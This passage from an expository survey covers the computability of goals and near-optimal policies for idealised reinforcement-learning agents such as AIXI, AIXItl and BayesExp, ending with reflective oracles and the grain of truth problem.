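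Wyeth and Hutter also caution that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The computability result cannot justify it either, because optimism has a matching result. If we give each ended history the utility of its *best* continuation, the utility never rises along a history, and for a computable utility a program can approximate the value of a computable policy from above. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking instead for a well-justified way to redistribute the missing probability, in the spirit of Solomonoff's rescaling. Rescaling avoids the choice between optimism and pessimism, but the rescaled probabilities are only limit computable, so we again lose approximation from below.

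## Which goals can no algorithm approximate?

So far, most goals have been easy to evaluate, and the difficulty has come from predicting the environment. Now suppose the agent knows its environment, which is computable and never ends. A program can then approximate the best value of every computable utility, so if no program can do this for some other goal, the difficulty comes from the goal.

As we saw, a machine with the right oracle can evaluate a goal if and only if the goal is continuous. But an agent only needs to know the value of its options after a finite history. An ordinary computer can approximate that value for some discontinuous goals, but not for some continuous ones.

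### Rewards that depend on a hard question

Suppose the agent observes a fair coin toss at every step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, until the first tails. All later percepts are blank. If there were $n$ ones, the goal assigns 1/2 to every later action $\alpha$. It assigns every later action $\beta$ a 1 if program $n$ has a certain property and a 0 if it doesn't. The discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$.

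These rewards are part of the utility function and never appear in a percept, so the agent cannot learn them by trying $\beta$. Putting the rewards in the utility function also avoids the earlier obstacle that no environment in AIXI's class can deliver a reward of 0 exactly when a program never halts. The discount makes the utility continuous whatever the property is.

With these weights, the next step always holds half of the remaining weight. If program $n$ has the property, taking $\beta$ forever has a normalised value of 1, and taking $\alpha$ once before switching to $\beta$ has a value of 3/4. If it lacks the property, taking $\alpha$ forever has a value of 1/2, and taking $\beta$ once before switching to $\alpha$ has a value of 1/4. A wrong action therefore lowers the value by at least 1/4, however well the agent acts afterwards. So for any $\varepsilon < 1/4$, an ε-optimal policy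 takes $\beta$ after $n$ ones and a 0 if and only if program $n$ has the property, and we can use the policy to decide the property.

The division by $\Gamma_t$ is essential here. Without it, losses would be measured in units of utility, and an agent that has just seen $n$ ones and a 0 could lose at most $2^{-n-2}$ in total. If we ignored losses below 0.01, the agent would need the right answers only for $n = 0$ to 4, and a program can store those five answers.

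Let the property be that program $n$ halts. No ε-optimal policy with $\varepsilon < 1/4$ is computable, since computing one would solve the halting problem. But an exactly optimal policy is limit computable. A program can output $\alpha$ at first, run program $n$, and switch to $\beta$ if program $n$ halts. A program can also approximate the best value from below by printing 1/2 until program $n$ halts and 1 afterwards.

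Now let the property be that program $n$ halts on every input. A limit-computable policy with $\varepsilon < 1/4$ would give us a program that makes a sequence of yes-or-no guesses about each $n$ and eventually settles on the right answer. For any such program, we can construct a program $d$ on which it fails. By Kleene's recursion theorem, $d$ can refer to its own number, so it can compute the guesses about itself. On input $x$, $d$ goes through these guesses in order and halts once more than $x$ of them have been "no".

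- If the guesses settle on "yes", there are only finitely many guesses of "no", and $d$ runs forever on all large inputs.
- If they settle on "no", there are infinitely many guesses of "no", and $d$ halts on every input.

The guesser is wrong about $d$ in both cases. Although the goal is continuous and the environment only produces coin flips, no limit-computable policy achieves a value within 1/4 of the best.

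The best value is in $\Pi_2$, and a machine with an oracle for a $\Sigma_2$-complete problem can follow an optimal policy. For any given level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a hard enough property gives a continuous goal whose near-optimal policies lie above that level. Wyeth and Hutter plan to study utilities at higher levels. Their theorem on lower semicomputable values covers the version based on halting, where a program can approximate the rewards from below, but not the version based on halting on every input.

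### Reaching a state and avoiding one

Discontinuous goals usually have no discount. If the goal is to eventually reach a target state, the utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the best value $V_*(h)$ is the highest probability of success that any policy achieves after the history $h$.

Let $V_k(h)$ be the highest probability of reaching the target within the next $k$ steps. A program can compute $V_k(h)$ in a known computable environment. As $k$ grows, $V_k(h)$ rises to the best value, $V_*(h)$, so $V_*(h)$ is lower semicomputable. It is not always computable, because the environment might run program $n$ and move the agent to the target when the program halts.

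There may be no optimal policy. We can turn the reward in the waiting example into a probability, so that an agent that first acts at step $t$ reaches the target with probability $1 - 1/t$ and otherwise never does.

An ε-optimal policy does exist, and at least one such policy is limit computable. Under this policy, the agent sets a deadline. Comparing actions one step at a time would not find the policy, because waiting never looks like a mistake. The agent chooses a deadline $k$ for which $V_k(h)$ is within $\varepsilon/4$ of $V_*(h)$, then follows the best plan for reaching the target by then. It keeps that deadline as time passes and sets a new one only if its chance of meeting the old one has dropped more than $3\varepsilon/4$ below the best value.

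Following a plan leaves the chance of success unchanged on average, while each new deadline raises it by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Since the chance can't exceed 1, the agent changes its deadline at most $2/\varepsilon$ times on average. It therefore eventually stops changing its deadline. Its overall chance of success is at least what it was at the start, which was within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The same argument works after any other history.

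A machine with a halting oracle can approximate $V_*$ and $V_k$ well enough to apply this rule with slightly adjusted margins, and it can compute the current deadline from the history. The policy is therefore limit computable. The same machine can also approximate the probabilities in $\xi$, so for any $\varepsilon$, AIXI too can pursue this goal to within $\varepsilon$ using a limit-computable policy, even though the goal is discontinuous.

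No computable policy can do this in general. We can show this with the earlier environment that runs program $n$ on the input $n$, where $\alpha$ is right if the output is 0 and $\beta$ is right if it is 1. If the right action leads to the target once the program halts, then the right action has value 1 and the wrong one has value 0.

For the goal of never entering a certain state, the approximations come from above. The best chance of staying out for $m$ steps is computable, and it falls as $m$ grows. Its limit is the best chance of staying out forever, because the space of policies is compact, so the best value is in $\Pi_1$. The histories that never enter the state form a $\Pi_1$ class, a standard notion in logic. *Effectively Closed Sets* (2012) defines these classes as the sets of infinite paths through computable trees. Here the tree consists of all finite histories that have stayed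 out of the state.

This utility only jumps downward, so an optimal policy exists. We can also compare single actions again. If the agent loses at most $\varepsilon\,2^{-k}$ at step $k$, its total loss is at most $\varepsilon$, and by the earlier proof for upper semicontinuous utilities, its actual chance of staying out is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A halting oracle lets us compare actions this precisely, so this $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is limit computable.

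### Avoiding a state in an environment that may end

Now suppose the environment may end and histories that end contribute no value, as in the iterative value. The goal of never entering the state then also requires surviving forever. Let $p_m$ be the highest probability of surviving $m$ steps without entering the state. A machine with a halting oracle can compute each $p_m$ to any precision, and $p_m$ falls as $m$ grows, so the best value is in $\Pi_2$, like the iterative value.

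It cannot be lower. In the earlier environment that runs program $n$ on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, the forbidden state never occurs, but the agent survives forever only if every run halts. Deciding whether the value is 1 or 0 therefore means answering a $\Pi_2$-complete question.

To rule out a limit-computable policy, we need two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. We again use the disjoint sets $A$ and $B$ that no set in $\Delta_2$ separates. The program $p_n$ halts on every input unless $n$ is in $B$, and $q_n$ halts on every input unless $n$ is in $A$. Action $\alpha$ leads to the run of $p_n$ on all inputs, and $\beta$ leads to the run of $q_n$ on all inputs. If $n$ is in $A$, only $\alpha$ lets the agent survive, and if $n$ is in $B$, only $\beta$ does. Any ε-optimal policy with $\varepsilon < 1$ would therefore separate the two sets, so none is limit computable.

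The answer depends on how we score a history that ends. Suppose it counts as a success if the agent never entered the state. Then failure means entering the state, and a program can approximate the lowest possible probability of failure from below. The best value is therefore back in $\Pi_1$ at the start, and in $\Delta_2$ after a history because of the division. But such an agent would be willing to end the environment, like the agents with negative rewards.

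The level rises again if the agent has to reach a target and then survive forever. Suppose the agent picks a number $i$ and reaches the target, and the environment then takes a program determined by $n$ and $i$ and runs it on every input. The agent can succeed exactly if there is some $i$ for which the program halts on every input, which is a $\Sigma_3$ statement.

### Visiting a state infinitely often

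In a known environment that never ends, the best value can lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy if the goal is to visit a state infinitely often.

The hierarchy only has quantifiers over numbers. A $\Sigma^1_1$ statement says that there is an infinite sequence $f$ of natural numbers that meets some arithmetical condition, and the superscript 1 marks this quantifier over sequences. Every $\Sigma^1_1$ statement about $n$ is equivalent to one of the form

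$$\exists f\; \forall k\;\; R\big(n, f(0), \dots, f(k)\big)$$

with a checkable relation $R$. The finite sequences that pass the check at every step so far form a tree, and $f$ is an infinite path through it. Every arithmetical statement is also a $\Sigma^1_1$ statement, so a $\Sigma^1_1$-complete problem is at least as hard as every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If it belonged to one of these levels, all the levels above would collapse into that one.

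The agent can encode such a path with two actions. To choose the number $k$, it takes $\beta$ $k$ times and then $\alpha$ once, so $\beta\beta\alpha\,\alpha\,\beta\alpha$ encodes 2, 0, 1. After each $\alpha$, the environment checks the sequence so far. If the sequence passes, the agent visits the marked state for one step, and if it fails, the agent never visits that state again. The environment gives $n$ at the start with ones and a 0, as before.

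If the tree for $n$ has an infinite path, the agent can spell it out and visit the marked state infinitely often. If it has none, every policy either eventually fails a check or takes $\beta$ forever on one number. The best value after $n$ ones and a 0 is therefore 1 if the $\Sigma^1_1$ statement is true and 0 if it is false. So the best value for "infinitely often" can be $\Sigma^1_1$-hard, even in a deterministic, computable environment.

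David Harel proved the underlying result in *Effective transformations on infinite trees, with applications to high undecidability, dominoes, and fairness* (1986). It concerns nondeterministic Turing machines, which may have several permitted moves at each step. As *Three Applications to Rational Relations of the High Undecidability of the Infinite Post Correspondence Problem* (2011) states the result, it is $\Sigma^1_1$-complete to decide whether such a machine, started on a blank tape, has a run that returns to its initial state infinitely often. If an agent chooses the moves, the machine is already an environment of the kind we need. *Restricted Chase Termination* (2025) adapts Harel's proof to machines where the recurring state need not be the initial one, and shows that deciding whether no such run exists is $\Pi^1_1$-complete. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) describes Harel's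 idea as translating a tree whose nodes can have infinitely many branches into one whose nodes have finitely many, with some nodes marked. Infinite paths in the first tree become paths with infinitely many marks in the second.

The goal of never entering a state also requires an infinite sequence of actions, but by compactness, an infinite safe sequence exists exactly if there are safe sequences of every finite length, which removes the quantifier over infinite sequences. This equivalence fails for the goal of visiting a state infinitely often. For example, if the agent first names a number $k$ and then gets exactly $k$ visits, it can get any finite number of visits but cannot get infinitely many.

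For any $\varepsilon < 1$, no ε-optimal policy in the tree environment is in the arithmetical hierarchy either. Suppose one were. After $n$ ones and a 0, its actions determine a single infinite history, and the statement about $n$ is true exactly if this history contains infinitely many visits. "For every $m$ there is a visit after step $m$" is an arithmetical statement about the policy, so the $\Sigma^1_1$-complete problem would be arithmetical too, which is impossible. The environment still has an optimal policy, which spells out an infinite path whenever there is one.

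The difficulty comes from searching through all policies. For a single computable policy, the chance of infinitely many visits is only in $\Pi_2$, because a machine with a halting oracle can compute the chance of at least one visit after step $m$, and that chance decreases to the chance of infinitely many visits as $m$ grows.

This goal, too, may have no optimal policy. If the agent in the modified waiting example stays in the target state forever once it arrives, then reaching that state is the same as visiting it infinitely often. Wyeth and Hutter remark that optimal policies are often undefined for tail events, which no finite part of the history can settle, so they restrict their theory to preferences about events at finite times.

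### The long-run average

Let $R_m$ be the average of the first $m$ rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise the long-run value of this average, which its first billion rewards don't affect. The average may fluctuate forever, so we have to choose whether the agent maximises its lower or upper limit. The lower limit is the highest level the average eventually stays above, and the upper limit is the highest level it keeps returning to, both up to any small margin. This choice greatly changes how difficult the goal is.

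For the lower limit, the best value is

$$V_*(h) = \sup_{M}\; \inf_{N \ge M}\; \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\min_{M \le m \le N} R_m \,\Big|\, h\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the step from which the average has to stay high. For a fixed $M$, the goal resembles staying out of a state, because a finite history is enough to detect that the average has dropped. Compactness again lets us consider finite horizons $N$. A program can compute the maximum for given $M$ and $N$, and a halting oracle can find the infimum over $N$. Increasing $M$ then approximates the best value from below, so the best value is in $\Sigma_2$.

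The following environment shows that it can be no lower. To test a statement "there is an $i$ such that for all $j$, $R(n,i,j)$", the environment starts with $i = 0$ and checks $j = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, giving a reward of 1 per step. If a check fails at step $t$, it gives no reward for the next $t^2$ steps and then moves on to the next $i$. If some $i$ passes every check, the environment eventually reaches the first such $i$ and stays there, so the average reward tends to 1. Otherwise, the average keeps dropping to $1/(1+t)$ or less for larger and larger $t$, so its lower limit is 0. If $\alpha$ leads to such a test for the set $A$ and $\beta$ to one for $B$, an ε-optimal policy with $\varepsilon < 1$ would again separate the two sets, so it is not limit computable.

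We can reuse the tree environment for the upper limit. Whenever the agent visits the marked state at step $t$, the environment gives a reward of 1 on each of the next $t^2$ steps, whatever the agent does. It gives no reward at other times. The average reward then gets arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often if the agent visits the marked state infinitely many times, and tends to 0 otherwise. The best value can therefore be $\Sigma^1_1$-hard, and near-optimal policies may again lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

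All these constructions need environments with infinitely many states. If the environment has finitely many states and the agent knows the transition probabilities as rational numbers, standard algorithms compute the best value for the reaching, avoiding and recurrence goals and for both averages.

### Utilities without a bound

For an unbounded utility, there may be no expected value to approximate. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives an input to an unknown function and receives a natural number as output. The theorem makes three assumptions:

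- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with its data so far.
- Some positive computable function of a program's number is a lower bound on the probability of the function it computes.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

Then the expected utility of every untested input diverges, so in this setting a computable utility function's expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

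The proof uses a variant of the busy beaver function. Let $B(j)$ be the largest output on the given input among the programs numbered up to $j$ that halt on it. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each $j$, we turn the program that produces $B(j)$ into a hypothesis that fits the data and has a utility of at least $B(j)$ in absolute value. The reciprocal of the hypothesis's probability is at most some computable function of $j$, so for infinitely many $j$ the utility's absolute value exceeds this reciprocal. The expected utility is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of absolute value 1 or more, which cannot converge.

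The forum discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* shows how much the first assumption matters. The proposed counterexample uses its own set of possible worlds, but a reply points out that the theorem requires every computable function that fits the data to be a hypothesis.

De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment forever and has a utility function $U$ on infinite percept sequences. $U$ need not be computable, as long as a program can sometimes confirm a lower bound on it from a finite part of the sequence, and these lower bounds get arbitrarily high. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If $-U$ also meets these conditions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

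This is consistent with the earlier result that every continuous utility, and so every computable one, is bounded. That result relies on compactness, which requires finitely many actions and percepts. De Blanc allows any natural number as a percept, so a utility equal to the first percept is computable, continuous and unbounded.

Even with finitely many possible percepts, the theorem applies to some discontinuous utilities. One example is the number of zeros before the first 1, or 0 if a 1 never appears. This utility is unbounded, and a program can confirm its value once the 1 appears, so the expected utility under the universal mixture is infinite for every policy. The utility is discontinuous only at the all-zeros sequence, which has utility 0 but is close to sequences with arbitrarily large utilities.

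De Blanc lists several ways out: a utility that depends on more than percepts, fewer hypotheses, a bounded utility, or an uncomputable one. His example of the last is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, the length of the shortest program that prints it. He writes that this utility is unbounded but has a finite expectation. That is right for computable policies if program $i$ has a prior weight of $2^{-i}$, as in his example of a hypothesis space, but it fails for AIXI's weights. An environment that displays the number $n$ over and over has a weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$ and percepts of complexity about $K(n)$, up to constants, so the expectation includes a constant share of

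$$\sum_n 2^{-K(n)}\, K(n) = \infty .$$

To see that the sum diverges, let $p(n)$ be proportional to $1/(n \log^2 n)$. This is a computable probability distribution, so $2^{-K(n)}$ is at least a constant times $p(n)$. Since $x \log(1/x)$ is increasing for small $x$, the sum is at least a constant times the sum of $p(n)\log(1/p(n))$. These terms are roughly $1/(n\log n)$, and their sum diverges. An uncomputable utility that grows more slowly can still have a finite expectation.

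### Seeking knowledge

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have goals that depend on their own predictions. The entropy-seeking agent maximises expected surprise, where a percept of probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits. The information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. Random noise is an endless source of surprise for the entropy-seeking agent, but the information-seeking agent soon gains little from it, because more flips of a coin known to be fair reveal nothing about the environment.

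Both agents use the rescaled mixture $\xi_{\text{norm}}$, and Leike and Hutter show why with an example. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. After $\alpha$, each produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept reveals which environment it is. After $\beta$, both produce the same percept with probability 0.5. Without rescaling, the entropy formula gives 0.432 bits for $\alpha$ and 0.5 bits for $\beta$. The agent therefore prefers $\beta$, even though it learns nothing from it, because the missing probability adds to the entropy.

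With a finite horizon, Leike and Hutter find that the best value is limit computable for both agents, that optimal policies are in $\Delta_3$, and that ε-optimal policies are limit computable. Their proof for the information-seeking agent cites only the rules for sums, products and logarithms, but the formula contains an infinite sum over environments. This gap is easy to fix. For a given history and horizon, each environment contributes at most a constant times its weight, so a machine with a halting oracle can tell when the remaining environments contribute too little to matter.

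For an infinite horizon with discounting, their levels are one higher: $\Delta_3$ for the value, $\Delta_4$ for optimal policies and $\Delta_3$ for ε-optimal ones. For the entropy-seeking agent, total entropy cannot fall as the horizon grows, contrary to their argument, because $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ is a proper measure and additional percepts never reduce the total. Only single terms of the sum can fall.

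The earlier bound that keeps the entropy-seeking agent's discounted value in $\Delta_2$ also applies to the information-seeking agent, because the expected information from a percept is at most the percept's entropy. So if we weight each agent's gain at step $t$ by $\gamma_t$, both agents stay at the same levels of the arithmetical hierarchy as with a finite horizon.

Discounted surprise is another continuous goal, but computing its rewards requires an oracle. The mixture includes an environment that generates every percept uniformly at random, so with four possible percepts, the total surprise of a $t$-step history is at most $2t$ bits plus a constant. If the surprise at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, surprises after a late enough step hardly matter, whatever they are. But computing any surprise requires the probabilities of $\xi_{\text{norm}}$, which are only limit computable.

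Without a discount, expected surprise and expected information gain are both infinite over an infinite future. Surprise is infinite because some environments produce random coin flips forever. Information gain is infinite because AIXI's weights over environments have infinite entropy. An agent that learns which number $n$ the environment keeps displaying gains about $K(n)$ bits, where $K(n)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $n$, and the average of $K(n)$ under these weights is infinite.

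### The goals side by side

For each kind of environment, the table lists the worst case for the best value across all environments of that kind. "Not always" means that at least one environment of that kind is a counterexample. Unless otherwise noted, the agent knows its environment, which is computable and never ends.

| Goal | Continuous? | Level of the best value | Does an optimal policy exist? | Is some ε-optimal policy limit computable for every ε > 0? |
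|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any computable utility, finitely many percepts | yes | $\Delta_1$ | yes | yes |
| $\beta$ pays if program $n$ halts | yes | $\Sigma_1$ | yes | yes |
| $\beta$ pays if program $n$ halts on every input | yes | $\Pi_2$ | yes | no |
| Reach a state some day | no | $\Sigma_1$ | not always | yes |
| Never enter a state | no | $\Pi_1$ | yes | yes |
| Never enter a state, if the environment may end and ended histories count for nothing | no | $\Pi_2$ | yes | not always |
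| Long-run average, lower limit | no | $\Sigma_2$ | not always | not always |
| Long-run average, upper limit | no | $\Sigma^1_1$-hard | not always | not always |
| Visit a state infinitely often | no | $\Sigma^1_1$-hard | not always | not always |
| Discounted surprise, with AIXI's rescaled beliefs | yes | $\Delta_2$ | yes | yes |
| Unbounded computable utility, infinitely many percepts, with AIXI's beliefs | yes | infinite or undefined | no meaningful one | no meaningful one |

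## What is a limit-computable agent good for?

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable. AIXI describes how an agent would learn and act with unlimited computing time, and they consider such an ideal useless if no ordinary computer can approximate it. Requiring full computability would be too strict because, as they point out, optimal planning is already undecidable in partially observable Markov decision processes, where the agent sees only part of the environment's current state.

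Limit computability is a weak requirement, since even a policy that always takes action $\alpha$ satisfies it. It also rules out some good ideals if we apply it literally. For at least one universal mixture, exactly optimal AIXI is not limit computable, but for every ε > 0, some limit-computable policy comes within ε of its value. The requirement therefore makes more sense for near-optimal policies. But even then, a limit-computable policy is only the limit of a sequence of computable approximations, and a real agent has to act after finitely many steps of computation.

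### An answer that may still change

Suppose an agent has to choose once between two actions. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain program halts, and no more percepts if it doesn't. The program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it.

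An anytime algorithm for this choice answers $\alpha$, runs the program, and changes its answer to $\beta$ if the program halts. If the conjecture is true, the answer is right from the start. If it is false, the algorithm will eventually change its answer, perhaps after $10^{100}$ steps, and an agent that acts before then gets only half the reward it could have had. While the program is still running, we can't tell whether the answer will change. There is also no computable rule for how long to wait, since such a rule would solve the halting problem.

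An agent must eventually stop calculating and act. If it uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, even one that allows $2^t$ steps before the $t$-th action, the algorithm and the rule together form a computable policy. As we saw, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI for any $\varepsilon < 1$.

The approximations do guarantee something weaker. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy we get by stopping the algorithm after $k$ rounds, and let $\pi$ be the limit of these policies. For any finite set of histories, $\pi_k$ agrees with $\pi$ on the whole set once $k$ is large enough. With geometric discounting at 0.99, less than one percent of the total weight comes after step 459, and there are only finitely many histories up to that length. So for all large enough $k$, the value of $\pi_k$ at the start is within 0.01 of the value of $\pi$. The same argument works after any other fixed history, but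 no single $k$ is enough for all histories, because for every $k$ there are histories after which $\pi_k$ loses at least 0.99 in value.

### AIXItl and its proofs

An agent that knows a lower bound on a plan's value has a guarantee, even if it doesn't know how much better it could do. Hutter's AIXItl, which he introduced together with AIXI in 2000, uses such bounds. The letters $t$ and $l$ stand for limits on computing time and program length. AIXItl considers programs that take a history and output an action together with a claim about the value of following the program from then on. It works as follows:

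1. It goes through all proofs up to some length in a formal system and collects the programs that provably never claim too much.
2. It keeps only programs of at most $l$ bits, and allows each one $t$ steps of computation for every action. A program that takes longer counts as claiming 0.
3. After each history, it runs all these programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest claim.

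Without the proofs, a program that always outputs the highest possible value estimate would be selected. The search is finite, but with $l = 100$, there can be more than $10^{30}$ programs to run before each action.

As we raise the limits on time, program length and proof length, the highest claim after a given history never falls. It reaches the optimal value only if some programs make claims arbitrarily close to that value and the formal system can prove that these programs' claims are never too high.

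The first condition holds for the recursive value with nonnegative rewards, which a program can approximate from below if we don't divide by the probability of the history. For example, a program can approximate the universal mixture $\xi$ from below for $k$ rounds and plan with these lower bounds. The values it claims are never too high, and they approach the optimal value as $k$ grows. The second condition then requires only a formal system that can verify this simple program, so it doesn't matter that every such system leaves other true statements unproved.

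AIXItl cannot converge in general for the iterative value over an infinite future, because for some universal mixtures no program can produce estimates that converge to the optimal value. If AIXItl did converge, listing all provable claims would produce such estimates, as lower bounds that rise to the optimal value.

A high claim also doesn't guarantee a high reward. Suppose a program truthfully claims 0.9 now but will claim 0 after the next percept. The proofs only rule out claims that are too high, so a program can do this. Another program always claims 0.1, and following it is worth exactly that. AIXItl follows the first program for one step, then switches to the second and gets only about 0.1.

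We can fix this by requiring a stronger proof, one showing that each claim is at most the expected next reward plus the expected next claim, suitably weighted and with the time limit in force. Let $C(h)$ be the highest claim after a history $h$. For the program that makes this claim, the weighted sum of the expected next reward and its own expected next claim is at least $C(h)$. AIXItl's highest claim at the next step is at least as high as that program's, so repeating the argument shows that AIXItl's own value is at least $C(h)$. Programs that plan with fixed lower bounds on $\xi$ meet the stronger requirement if they have enough time, so convergence isn't lost.

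Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, write that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing time. For AIXItl, the guarantee applies to the highest claimed value, and the agent's true value may fall for a time. The agent gets worse, for example, if a program that claims 0.4 and is worth 0.4 replaces one that claims 0.3 but is worth 0.9. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force versions of these algorithms need very rapidly growing resources to improve linearly. Restricting AIXI's hypotheses can also make it computable, for example with Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which favours environments that are fast to compute, but they consider these versions impractical too.

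### A standard that only uncomputable agents can meet

Coming close to AIXI is only as good as having AIXI's beliefs. With some reference machines, AIXI never explores, so it can miss large rewards that a short experiment would have revealed. Leike and Hutter therefore turn to a standard that depends only on the true environment $\mu$. A policy $\pi$ is weakly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

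$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \big[ V_*(h_k) - V(\pi, h_k) \big] \;\longrightarrow\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $h_k$ is the history before step $k$ and both values are those in $\mu$. The bracket is the loss compared with the best policy for $\mu$. Only the average loss has to vanish, so the agent may still do badly infinitely often if this becomes rare enough.

No computable policy meets this standard for all computable environments, because each one loses 1 at every step in the environment described earlier, which rewards only the actions that policy would not take. The lowest $\Delta$ level at which such a policy could exist is therefore $\Delta_2$. Leike and Hutter show that one does exist there for suitable discount functions, so a limit-computable agent can learn to act well, in this average sense, in every computable environment.

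### How BayesExp alternates between exploring and exploiting

The agent is a variant of BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis. It uses a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ that slowly tends to zero. At step $t$, it calculates how many bits of information about the environment it could expect to gain within the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.

- If the answer is more than $\varepsilon_t$, it follows an information-seeking policy for the whole horizon.
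- Otherwise, it follows AIXI for one step.

Following AIXI is safe when there is little to learn. Suppose the agent assigns 10% probability to the true environment, and no policy can expect to gain more than 0.001 bits of information. If we ignore missing probability, the expected gain is the belief-weighted average of each environment's divergence from the mixture. The true environment has a weight of 10%, so its divergence can be at most 0.01 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by divergence, the mixture's probability for any event within the horizon is then off by less than 0.06. This holds for every policy, including those the agent hasn't tried, so AIXI's choice is close to the best one in the true environment.

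The agent must also explore rarely enough. If its initial beliefs have an entropy of $E$ bits, it cannot expect to gain more than $E$ bits over its whole life. It therefore expects at most about $E/\varepsilon_t$ exploration phases by step $t$, each lasting about $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The expected share of its time that it spends exploring is at most about

$$\frac{E \cdot H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t}.$$

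In a true environment with initial weight $w$, the expected share can be at most $1/w$ times as large. This share tends to zero if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/(t\varepsilon_t)$ does, which is the condition in Leike and Hutter's theorem. If some computable sequence of positive, nonincreasing tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero and meets this condition, then some limit-computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments.

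(AIXI's usual weights have infinite entropy, so this estimate does not cover them. Weights proportional to $2^{-2K(\nu)}$ have finite entropy and are still positive for every environment. We are free to use them, because the theorem only claims that some such policy exists.)

Geometric discounting meets the condition. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon at step $10^{10}$ is 1,146 steps and the ratio is about 0.011. With $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, the horizon is about $t/\varepsilon_t$, so a single exploration phase takes more steps than the agent has taken so far, and the ratio grows without limit. Leike and Hutter cite Lattimore's result that no policy, BayesExp or any other, is weakly asymptotically optimal unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

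The original BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, which places it in $\Delta_3$, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. They replace AIXI with a policy within $2^{-t}$ of the best value, and the information-seeking policy with one within $\varepsilon_t/2$. The test of whether the expected gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$ must also be approximate, since the two numbers may be equal. A machine with a halting oracle can approximate the gain to within $\varepsilon_t/4$ and explore if the approximation is above $\varepsilon_t$. It then explores only if the true gain is above $\tfrac34\varepsilon_t$ and exploits only if it is below $\tfrac54\varepsilon_t$. These bounds are sufficient for both arguments.

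Leike and Hutter conclude that they have found the limit-computable ideal they were looking for, but its guarantee doesn't rule out disaster. Like the earlier guarantee for shrinking tolerances, it compares the agent only with what is still possible after the current history. The agent may press an unknown button to find out what it does, and if this ends all rewards forever, the agent's average loss still tends to zero. AIXI would not press the button if it thought the button was probably harmful. Leike connects asymptotic optimality to the total reward an agent loses over time, but only for environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes.

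### Environments that contain another AIXI

BayesExp's guarantee covers only computable environments, and AIXI's learning guarantee covers only environments in its class. Both guarantees can fail when the environment contains an agent as powerful as AIXI. Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies. At each step, each agent chooses $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The first agent gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets it if they differ. Each agent's environment includes the other's policy.

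All the environments that AIXI considers are lower semicomputable ($\Sigma_1$). AIXI's policy is not, because it is incomputable and any $\Sigma_1$ policy over finitely many actions is computable. So in general, an environment that depends on another AIXI's choices is not among those AIXI considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the problem as AIXI being harder to compute than the environments it considers.

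Adding all limit-computable environments to the class doesn't solve this. The proof that no AIXI is computable still works when every machine in it has a halting oracle, and it then shows that the optimal agent for the larger class is not limit computable, so this agent is also outside its own class.

In game theory, this is the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. We need a class of policies such that a player who considers all of them possible has a best response that is also in the class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. Wyeth and colleagues describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy cooperates until some fixed step or until someone defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these policies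 is also in the class. But we would like a class that contains at least all computable policies.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a solution, the reflective oracle, in 2015. It answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. If we ask whether a program outputs $\alpha$ with probability above $p$, the oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. When a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs so that the probabilities sum to 1.

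The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs $\alpha$ with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

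The same freedom removes the extra level that ties cause. To compare two actions, the agent refers the oracle to a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + V_*(h\alpha) - V_*(h\beta)\big]$$

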